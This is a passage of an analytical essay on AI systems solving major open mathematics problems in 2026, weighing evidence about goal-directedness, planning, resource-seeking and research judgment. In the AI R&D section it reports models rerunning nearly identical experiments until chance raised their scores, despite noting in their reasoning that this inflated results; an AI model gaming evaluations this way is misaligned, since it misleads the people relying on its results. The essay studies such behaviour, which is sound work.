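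OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its system found such a flow. On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. The "easier" problems included a similar question about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with ν = 0. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of this question without an outside force in about 50 hours.

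People then judged that Navier–Stokes had become the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium Prize problems, and gave those agents the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched to a better version of the model partway through.

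The group that found the proof had received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents working at once. The group finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to write and check a Lean proof. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the computing cost several million dollars.

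The campaign was goal-directed at several levels. The agents had a mathematical target, and people kept that target while changing the methods and the allocation of computing power. Using the Euler solution also looks like planning, but OpenAI says the solution was a surprise, so people may have recognized its usefulness only afterward.

An individual agent may not have had an especially long horizon. Dividing 130 billion tokens by 10,000 agents gives about 13 million tokens each, or fewer if new agents replaced some of the originals. The search could outlast any one agent's work because agents passed results to one another.

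Unlike Bostrom's imagined AI, OpenAI's agents got more computing power because people decided to provide it. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents but doesn't describe what the monitoring found. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether the agents would have sought more computing power themselves.

### Hundreds of results from single prompts

On October 6 OpenAI released a much larger set of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems, 63% of them fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, counts 722 papers. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

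*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used at the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes campaign used at least 6,500 times as many tokens as a typical October result, but its average token use per agent falls within the same range.

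A model given a single prompt can still work over a long horizon if it writes millions of tokens, which gives it room to try one approach, abandon it and start another. With no human suggesting the next idea, the model or its harness has to respond to obstacles. In that respect the October results are better evidence of goal-directed work by a machine than the Navier–Stokes result, which took much longer but had more human steering.

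These results are weaker evidence about planning. The model might have planned each proof, or it might have made many loosely related attempts until one succeeded. The original reasoning would help show which, but OpenAI published only summaries of it, for only ten results. We also don't know whether Navier–Stokes needed a campaign, because OpenAI doesn't say whether one agent could have solved it with more time.

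### Optimization and other results in November

On November 24 OpenAI released solutions to two major problems about linear programming, the task of finding the best value of a quantity under linear limits, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses. The choices that satisfy the limits form a polytope, a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The simplex method, the classic way to find the best choice, moves along the polytope's edges from corner to corner.

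In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that any two corners of a polytope are at most n − d edges apart, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has n = 6 and d = 3, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but the maximum distance might still have been bounded by a polynomial in n and d. OpenAI's model disproved this weaker claim, known as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that a simplex method that only moves from corner to corner therefore cannot always be fast. Real programs use additional tricks, so the practical effect is small.

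The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps it needs is bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms could need more steps when the numbers in a problem had more digits.

Kalai led open online collaborations on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and on the sunflower conjecture in 2015 and 2016, as he recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). OpenAI's release settled both conjectures. A sunflower is a family of sets in which every two sets have exactly the same elements in common, such as {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. OpenAI's model proved Erdős and Richard Rado's conjecture that, for any number of sets k, there is a constant C such that any collection of more than C^w sets of w elements each includes a sunflower of k sets.

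The day before, Anthropic and then OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture by Leslie Valiant about two similar formulas. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, programs can still calculate the determinant efficiently with additions and multiplications. Valiant conjectured that no such method is efficient for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a slightly stronger bound than OpenAI's. For an n × n table, it shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

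exp(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c > 0, which is faster than any polynomial in n.

We can't yet say how long a search the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture needed. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed its computing time, the instructions given to the model or the amount of human steering.

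### Knowing which problem to try

After OpenAI announced its August results, other models could solve some of the same problems. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic gave the ten problems to his company's Fable model, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five in 24 hours. Alpöge thought the two models had found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, so Fable was probably not just repeating OpenAI's proofs.

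This suggests that some of the difficulty was in knowing which problems to try. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) repeats a rumor that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get its ten results. If that is true and every attempt cost the same, trying only those ten would have cost a fiftieth as much.

A well-chosen problem was not enough for every model, though. One of Fable's five results concerned quantum parallel repetition, or how quickly the chance of winning a certain kind of game falls when one plays many copies at once. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version in 2016, tried GPT-5.5 on the full problem about a month before OpenAI's announcement. It made little progress, even though AI was about to solve the problem.

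Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was open, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier. This may be because the model learned from human writing, where a solution seldom follows a statement that a problem is open.

People respond to this kind of information too. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort partly because of a false rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and partly because its new model was strong. The rumor concerned Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. In his statement, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from the work he and Alpöge had done with its models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, but that it cannot rule out that anonymized data from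 the pair's use of its products improved its models.

Choosing a target from an existing list does not require foresight. A company can try every problem and keep the solutions, which is a selection process even if each attempt is goal-directed. However, people posed the listed problems because they thought the answers would matter.

### Counterexamples and known techniques

One criticism of these results is that many are counterexamples, which may be easier to find than general proofs. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. The November results include general proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the sunflower conjecture, as well as a general linear programming algorithm. The criticism applies to the unit distance and Hirsch results but not to most of the later ones.

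Finding a counterexample can require much the same work as proving a general theorem, as it did in the Hirsch disproof. PatternBoost found its counterexample by scoring many candidates, but the polytopes in the Hirsch disproof are too large to score. Huiberts, who asked an AI, gives the dimension of the smallest one as 10^(10^19), and no computer could list the corners of such a shape. The model instead had to prove that the shape exists and that some of its corners are far apart.

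A more plausible criticism is that AI only applies known techniques in new places. Feng and colleagues write that Aletheia's successes seemed to come from clever manipulation or broad knowledge rather than what mathematicians would call real creativity, though they admit this is subjective. The Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy. Yuen says the proof about quantum games starts where his paper stopped and adds methods that specialists in other fields probably knew.

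In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credits all 372 October papers with clever new ideas. But he also writes as if mathematicians had yet to understand them, so this is an early impression. The later results need the same caution. Huiberts accepted the Hirsch disproof because of its Lean proof, before looking at the argument, and a Lean proof doesn't show whether its ideas are new.

The criticism also applies to much of human mathematics, including the work of Wiles and Deligne, who relied on borrowed methods. A new combination of known ideas can take years to find. The unit distance proof was useful to other mathematicians even though its tools came from an existing field.

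These results only partly resemble the work of Yudkowsky's "shallow mind", which combines memorized patterns with very deep search. Their reuse of known methods fits the memorized patterns. The very deep search fits less well, because a typical October result took only a few hours of computing, and a model that chose its steps by little more than trial and error would probably have needed much more.

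### Failed attempts

The published successes of 2026 are a biased sample, like the famous human ones. Willison asked how many problems OpenAI had spent money on in August without solving them. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each one. He did not say how many problems it had tried.

| Source of the results | Solved | Attempted | Share |
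|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 13, of which 4 were new at least in part | 700 | 1.9% (0.6% new) |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 9 | 353 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August | 10 | About 500, according to a rumor | 2% |
| OpenAI, October | 372, including partial solutions | About 4,000 | 9.3% |

These percentages don't measure how fast AI improved, because the lists contain different problems and the systems had different budgets. Even in October, more than 90% of the attempts produced nothing that OpenAI released. That failure rate is affordable when an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, but much less so when it costs millions.

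Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the procedure or the failure rate in October. He was wrong about the failure rate, since OpenAI's release included statistics on the number of problems attempted. His complaint about the procedure was fairer, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results and outsiders could not tell whether the model had checked and revised its own work as Aletheia does.

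The failed attempts would help show whether mathematical discovery requires long searches. If most of them made steady progress until they ran out of time, longer searches should solve many more problems. If the model instead kept returning to the same mistaken idea, more time would help less than a new concept or a person's suggestion.

Epoch AI, a research group, has built a test that shows failures as clearly as successes. Epoch runs each system on the same 68 Erdős problems, with a default budget of $300 per problem, and publishes the code. The systems must write their proofs in a formal language, so a model that finds a correct argument but can't formalize it within the budget would still fail.

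## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, August to November 2026

In August, Anthropic's model Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and found a different result instead. A non-mathematician had set the target and left the mathematics to the model. AI companies seldom publish their failed attempts, but Anthropic released a detailed account of this one. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the hypothesis with Claude's help, choosing much of the approach himself.

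The Riemann zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex numbers s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros lie on the critical line, where the real part of s is 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a smooth estimate. If they are all on the line, the error is never much larger than √x. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate can then be off by only about a million. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis was true.

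### The August attempt

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model working on separate tasks. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

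Claude (2026) wrote up its result in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, which includes an appendix on how the search went. At the start of the second session, Claude replied that none of the ideas left over from the first was real progress and that more confidence would not change this. It agreed to continue on the understanding that it would report honestly whatever survived review. It then gave 23 agents different lines of attack. Each agent had to name the first unjustified step in its argument and test its idea on functions that resemble the zeta function but have zeros off the critical line, because an argument that also seemed to work for those functions had to be wrong.

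One agent, labeled E2, was studying a matrix built from the zeros. Its task was to limit the matrix's negative part, but that work produced nothing useful. It noticed, however, that counting the positive part gave information about how many zeros lie on the line. Each zero on the line adds at most one to this count. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair also adds at most one. Calculations with primes show that the count is at least 75 for every 100 zeros. If p pairs among those 100 zeros are off the line, the count is at most (100 − 2p) + p = 100 − p, so p is at most 25, and at least 50 of the 100 zeros are on the line.

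The best earlier result was 41.6%. Claude at first thought the new claim was probably wrong and sent it to three reviewing agents, each told to look for a different flaw. After the claim passed their review, Sumner asked whether the figure could go higher, and another agent found a sharper inequality that eventually raised it to 67.2%. The information about primes came from Hugh Montgomery's work on pairs of zeros. Other mathematicians had since shown that this part of his work does not depend on the Riemann hypothesis.

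Sumner set the distant goal, and the main copy of Claude chose the approaches and changed the target once E2 found something. E2 had a narrower goal and, like Montgomery, made its discovery by accident while looking for something else. Much of the persistence came from Sumner, because Claude had been ready to conclude that more effort was pointless. All these goals concerned mathematics, though the agents also had tools for running programs and downloading papers.

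### Stepanov's method

Anthropic didn't expect the August techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and the November proof is based mainly on a different idea. That idea derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for curves over finite number systems, where the counterpart of the hypothesis limits how many points a curve can have.

In simplified form, the method is to find a polynomial that is zero at every point being counted but not zero everywhere. Such a polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so there are at most D points. This bound is much lower if the polynomial has a zero of high multiplicity at each point, as (x − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at x = 3. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,050 shows that there are at most 1,050 points if its multiplicity at each point is 1, but at most 105 if its multiplicity is 10.

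A polynomial has multiplicity 2 or more at a point if both it and its derivative are zero there. Using the same idea for ordinary primes requires an analogue of multiplicity for the integers. Alpöge compares this to differentiating whole numbers, which has no obvious meaning.

### From October 6 to November 16

Since he was a student, Alpöge had planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and he had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. His timeline begins on October 6, the day OpenAI released a large set of results. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies the first entry as an argument from that release. Alpöge recognized the argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity.

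He was also working in what he calls a toy setting, apparently the finite number systems for which André Weil and Pierre Deligne had already proved counterparts of the hypothesis. By about October 19 he had a new, much simpler way to prove results like theirs. On October 20 he chose a particular sum over primes for the original problem. He decided to combine two ideas from the toy setting and guided the work to a situation where both might have counterparts.

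That situation involved theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, similar to a modular form, into another with a different group of symmetries. Alpöge and Claude considered applying lifts one after another, so that each would imitate one more unit of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which is a thousand lifts when X is one million. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of steps that astonished him, and says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The timeline ends on November 16 with a proof of a more general hypothesis, which also covers primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

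According to *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), the proof uses the chains to show that a combination of sums over primes stays below about x^(1/2) throughout certain ranges of x, which can start at arbitrarily large x. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would produce fluctuations of about x^0.6. At x = 10^20 these would be a hundred times larger than x^(1/2), and the proof shows that they would exceed the limit somewhere in those ranges. There can therefore be no zeros to the right of the critical line, and because the zeros are symmetric about the line, there are none to the left either.

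### A checked proof that nobody can explain

Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as Lean code, with a four-page note and no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code has 175,187 files, about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also produced a version in ordinary language, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and Alpöge chose not to publish it.

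The Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to confirm that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Two of the independent checkers that accepted the code come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, which resolves the concern that a fault in Lean's kernel might have let an error through. Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on other computers and got the same result.

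Understanding the proof is taking longer. Maier wrote on November 23 that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page draft guide, which reduces the central inequality to thirteen statements but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but omits the proof of one arithmetic bound. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater for Thorne's talk on December 1.

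This limits what anyone can conclude about the proof's originality. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That breadth is consistent with a model trained on far more than any one person has read. But the long chain of theta lifts could be a new idea, a known idea used in a new setting, or something in between, and people will need to understand the argument to tell which.

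### Who planned the proof?

| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Distant aim | Sumner | Alpöge |
| Choice of approach | Claude | Alpöge at first, then both |
| Decisive steps | Claude's subagents | Alpöge and Claude, with Claude ahead near the end |
| Time | Two sessions, one lasting a day and a half | About six weeks |
| Public record | Transcripts and Claude's paper | Alpöge's note and the code |

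One interpretation is that Alpöge directed the November work and Claude carried it out. He saw why OpenAI's argument mattered, chose the ideas to combine and found the right setting for them. Torres reports that Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's mostly single-prompt results of October. Without such guidance, Claude did not prove the hypothesis in August, and the OpenAI agents that started on the Millennium Prize problems in September had not reported a proof of it.

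Alpöge's choice of problem also mattered. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave an effort of this kind a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days. A system that used that estimate to pick problems would probably have picked a different one.

However, the comparison with August doesn't isolate Alpöge's contribution, because the November work lasted much longer, may have used a better model, and could build on an argument that OpenAI had not yet published in August. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) calls Alpöge unusually good at getting new theorems from AI. He assumes this is due both to skill and to access to better models and more computing power, but doesn't know how much each contributes.

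The other interpretation is that Claude did much of the planning, though Alpöge set the aim. The length of the chain determines the shape of the whole argument, so choosing it was more than carrying out instructions. Alpöge also says he has little mastery of the theory of symmetric functions on larger groups, which the later part of the proof relies on, so he could hardly have planned that part in detail.

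The first interpretation fits the early weeks better, and the second fits the last ones. Maier reads the announcement as crediting Claude with the whole idea of using a chain. Alpöge's own wording credits Claude more narrowly, with the chain's length, and says that the ideas from the toy setting led "us" to consider chains.

Even the length of the chain is uncertain evidence of planning. Claude might have worked out what a chain of √X lifts would achieve, tried several lengths, or proposed √X because square roots appear throughout the subject. Alpöge remarks that it is hard to see what else the length could have been.

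### What Alpöge's recollection can establish

Alpöge wrote his account within days of finishing the proof, whereas Henri Poincaré described his omnibus journey nearly thirty years later. Alpöge is a good witness to what he was trying to do, which approaches he suggested and which parts he didn't understand. Mathematicians have little reason to exaggerate how much of their own proof they can't follow. But he works for the company that makes Claude, and he announced the proof the day after the company's stock-market debut. He denies that the debut explains the timing.

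He can't observe how Claude arrived at a suggestion. After weeks of conversation, he may also have forgotten who first raised an idea or how many others they discarded. Claude compiled the timeline after a search, so it isn't purely his memory. He warns that he is partly paraphrasing Claude's summaries where the mathematics is outside his expertise, and that these passages may not make sense.

Complete logs of the conversations would settle some of this, since they would show when each idea appeared and include the failures. Researchers could measure how much Alpöge contributed by giving other number theorists the same model, or by giving the model the hypothesis and OpenAI's argument with no further guidance. These tests would now need a model that had never seen the proof.

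### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected

In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis. No public account of the August or November work describes Claude trying to get more computing power. This is evidence against the view that any AI able to help prove the hypothesis would behave like Bostrom's. It doesn't test Bostrom's example, because in the 2026 work people held the goal and decided when to continue.

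The August attempt is the more informative case, since Anthropic published detailed transcripts. After ten independent reviews, Claude judged that further checking would add nothing and recommended that a human number theorist read the argument. Bostrom's reasoning implies that an agent seeking certainty would instead keep checking its proof forever. Claude also refused to report the original problem as solved, despite pressure to succeed. But the attempt was not designed to test whether Claude would resist a new task or an order to stop.

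In 2021 Richard Ngo guessed that an AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis without acquiring resources along the way, and this looks right so far. The proof gives less support to his hope for a prover that knows only mathematics, because Claude is a general model and had an expert's help.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that, over three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argued that they therefore can't dismiss it as a famous problem that turned out to be easy for machines. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI.

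His warning is more about AI's capabilities than its goals. In 2021 he thought skill at proving theorems would transfer relatively slowly to skill at taking over the world. These views are compatible, because a training method may be extended to new subjects faster than a skill transfers to them. The proof is strong evidence that current methods work on very hard problems whose solutions can be checked reliably. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where a test may require an expensive training run and the result may be hard to interpret.

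## Choosing questions and building theories

People had posed nearly all the open problems that AI solved in 2026, and had defined the concepts in them. To do the open-ended part of mathematics, a system would also have to ask fruitful questions, invent concepts, and decide when to persist with an approach or change direction. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, lists generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for further progress.

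To choose questions well, a system needs some estimate of what matters. Lenat wrote AM's interestingness scores by hand, but researchers have since proposed measures that a program can calculate from mathematical statements and proofs.

### Measuring importance

For example, the square of every odd number is one more than a multiple of 8, as in 25 = 3 × 8 + 1. To prove this, we write the odd number as 2k + 1. Its square is 4k(k + 1) + 1, and either k or k + 1 is even, so 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8. Suppose the statement takes 10 words and the proof takes 30.

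Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, suggest measuring importance by

efficiency = length of the shortest proof / length of the statement

The efficiency of the fact about odd squares is 3. A high efficiency means people can quote a short statement instead of repeating a long argument. But "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", if true, would also be short to state and long to prove, and hardly anyone needs to know it.

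Another measure is usefulness in later proofs. If u proofs rely on a lemma, stating it once saves repeating its proof u − 1 times:

saving = (u − 1) × length of the proof − length of the statement

The lemma about odd squares adds 10 words if it is used once, but saves 20 words if it is used twice and 140 if it is used six times. *Compression is all you need* (2026) combines compression with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. PageRank gives a page more weight if heavily weighted pages link to it, so it would favor a lemma that important theorems use.

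Definitions also compress mathematics, often by an enormous factor. One entry in Mathlib, Lean's main library, is 7 symbols long but would take about 10^48 symbols with every definition written out. Yet *Compression is all you need* classes this entry as an abbreviation, which contributes little itself and has such a long expansion because of the deep concepts it mentions.

A third kind of measure is surprise, which is −log₂ p for a statement that the reader had given probability p. An odd square must leave a remainder of 1, 3, 5 or 7 when divided by 8. Someone who considered these equally likely gets −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits of surprise from the lemma that the remainder is always 1, while someone who already knows the lemma gets none. Random digits are surprising too, so this measure has the same weakness as novelty search.

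### What mathematicians single out

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested such measures against mathematicians' choices. He used three signs that people had singled out a theorem in Mathlib: its file lists it as a main result, it appears on a curated list such as "100 theorems", or its description gives it a name. For each sign, he measured how often a predictor ranked a theorem with that sign above one without it, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

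| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| Use in later proofs | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| All features known once the theorem is proved | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Features and language model together | 81% | 87% | 84% |

Adding later use to the features known at the start did not improve the predictions. The preferences were also largely shared. A single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted to each sign separately, and giving each field of mathematics its own weights did not help.

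So a simple formula can approximate part of mathematicians' taste, without planning and without waiting to see what happens to a theorem. However, people had already selected every theorem in Mathlib, which makes the task much easier than finding a few good statements among millions of program-generated ones. Gangloff studied theorems rather than definitions, and he measured what people notice, which may differ from what turns out to be fruitful.

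A program can also develop its own measure of how interesting a concept is. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), a language model evolved programs that score concepts, and a separate environment used the scores to build theories from basic definitions. The learned scores beat several alternatives, but only in elementary number theory and finite fields.

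### Credit that arrives late

The formula for savings gives every new lemma a negative score, because at most one proof has used it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that 100 proofs will use the lemma about odd squares, and that otherwise only one will. The expected saving is 0.05 × 99 × 30 − 10, or about 139 words. A program would therefore keep the lemma if it estimated future uses but discard it if it counted only past uses.

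Such an estimate is a value function for lemmas, and it is hard to train because a lemma can take decades to prove useful. Deligne's 1973 proof of the last Weil conjecture used a technique that Rankin published in 1939. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a reward 34 years away is worth about 3% of its full value. Training would also require dividing the credit between Rankin's technique and the many other results that Deligne used.

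A theorem's score can also fall after the theorem has turned out to be valuable. Barkeshli and colleagues' efficiency score depends on the shortest proof available at the time, so a new concept that makes an old theorem easy to prove lowers the theorem's score.

Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, draws a stronger conclusion in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). Collas argues that a trained ranking can only optimize an existing substitute for quality, whereas mathematicians want concepts they can build on, and nobody knows which concepts those are when the ranking is made. This is true, but people choose concepts under the same uncertainty. That uncertainty is a reason to keep many candidates and revise the ranking later, which is easy for a program as long as it can find the right lemma again.

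### Persisting and changing direction

The most detailed evidence about research judgment comes from a project on the Grothendieck constant, which arises from a problem about tables of numbers. Each row and column gets a sign, +1 or −1, and each number is multiplied by the signs of its row and column. The goal is to choose signs that make the total as large as possible, which is hard for large tables. An easier version replaces the signs with vectors of length 1. Its answer can be too large, but only by up to a fixed factor. The smallest factor that works for every table is the Grothendieck constant, whose exact value is unknown.

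*Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that worked on the constant between June 16 and July 24. A reasoning model chose directions and developed arguments, a coding agent ran calculations, and written reports carried the results from one session to the next. The run had about 240 sessions and 2,091 calls to the reasoning model, and cost an estimated $5,400. People steered it with about 40 written directives. The run raised the lower bound on the constant from about 1.677 to 6π/11, or about 1.714.

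The system first tried to improve the upper bound, which comes from methods for turning the vectors back into signs. In sessions 12 to 17 it tried six different kinds of change. All six failed for the same reason, and it began a seventh. The operators then told it to prove that no such method could do much better. Such a proof would give a lower bound on the constant, by an earlier theorem. The original problem statement had suggested this approach, but the system had not connected the suggestion with its own failures.

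It soon had a proof for the two-dimensional case and spent 14 sessions trying to extend it. The operators intervened again and told it to stop refining the special case and work on theory. In session 56 it found the key idea, which was to describe each method by two numbers, b₁ and b₃, and prove that

b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6

When methods are mixed, each of the two numbers for the mixture is a weighted average of the numbers for the individual methods, so if the inequality holds for two methods, it also holds for any mixture of them. The quantities in the earlier attempts did not average in this way.

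Li and colleagues conclude that the system was strong at carrying out a chosen step but much less reliable at choosing it. They attribute this weakness to models learning from finished papers, which leave out the failed attempts and the reasons for changing course. As long as the present limitations last, they expect human expertise to remain most valuable for tasks such as "deciding when to persist or reframe a direction".

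The system also lost track of what it had learned, including a result it needed only weeks later. In session 8 it proved a condition that would have exposed a false record in session 44, but by then the condition had dropped out of its summaries. The system had to prove it again before the operators could withdraw the record, 25 days later.

This is one project, and the people who steered it also judged the result. Nobody ran the same system without the directives, so we don't know whether it would eventually have changed direction. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. In the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude did change its target when one of its agents noticed something useful, though the new target was a standard question with an existing record.

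Another mathematician, Hofer (2026), describes a similar experience in *The Mathematician Leads*. He spent about two years developing the framework for a geometry project before he brought in an AI model, which did not choose the project's direction. He writes that models may excel when the framework is visible and lose direction while the problem is still being reformulated.

Published AI results also put less emphasis on what to study next. In *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, Ding (2026) compared AI and human texts about the same 11 problems, using classifiers trained to recognize features such as open questions. The AI texts scored 1.01 standard deviations higher on claiming to settle the problem, but 1.09 lower on raising further questions and 1.18 lower on explaining methods. These scores measure the writing rather than the thinking behind it. A company announcing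 a solution has an incentive to emphasize it, and a model asked only for a proof isn't expected to suggest further problems.

### Evidence from AI research

Some of the most careful tests of research judgment concern AI research rather than mathematics. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the programming. The model being tested describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Each of the eight tasks has a limit of 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

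The experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result counts against the idea that models are generally poor at deciding what to try next. But the tasks supplied the problem and a score that gave quick feedback, so they did not test whether a model can choose a good question or recognize progress that the score doesn't measure.

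An Epoch AI study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), also required a new idea. It gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method, and compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, although both wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the results.

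Newer models that already knew the human method also failed to match it. One of them, Fable 5.1, started to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Some of the difficulty was therefore in carrying out a known idea and persisting with it. Because of this, and because the study covers only one invention, its results don't establish that models can run experiments but can't invent concepts.

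In two other tests, models judge or propose research directly. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short on specific approaches. The comparison measures resemblance more than quality, because a proposal better than anything people did that year would also score badly. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers. Anthropic looked for cases where people agree, but still estimates that human researchers agree with these answers only 77% of the time, so the test can measure a model's judgment only roughly.

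### Models left to talk

People set the goals in all of these tests. Another approach is to let models converse freely and see whether they start doing mathematics. Agentic Workflows Book's *Why Models Rarely Aim for Mathematical Discovery* (2026), an online editorial from February, reports that they tend not to. It suggests that training rewards clear and engaging answers rather than hours of work on one conjecture, that a conversation has no lasting objective, and that models need outside tools to check their ideas.

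These reasons are plausible, but the editorial gives no data to support them. A controlled test would run many conversations from neutral openings, count how often they turn to mathematics, and vary the tools, memory and kind of training. If access to Lean alone made models pursue theorems, the models would have lacked only a way to check ideas. If they did so only when told to keep an objective, that would support the view that discovery needs a goal.

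Even if the observation is correct, it is weak evidence about undirected processes in general. Free conversation generates ideas but has no way to select the good ones or save them for later. Minimo had no target theorem either, but its rules allowed only mathematical statements. Most of its conjectures were dull, which suggests that it is easier to get a system to do mathematics than to get it to do worthwhile mathematics.

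### Is building theories a different kind of work?

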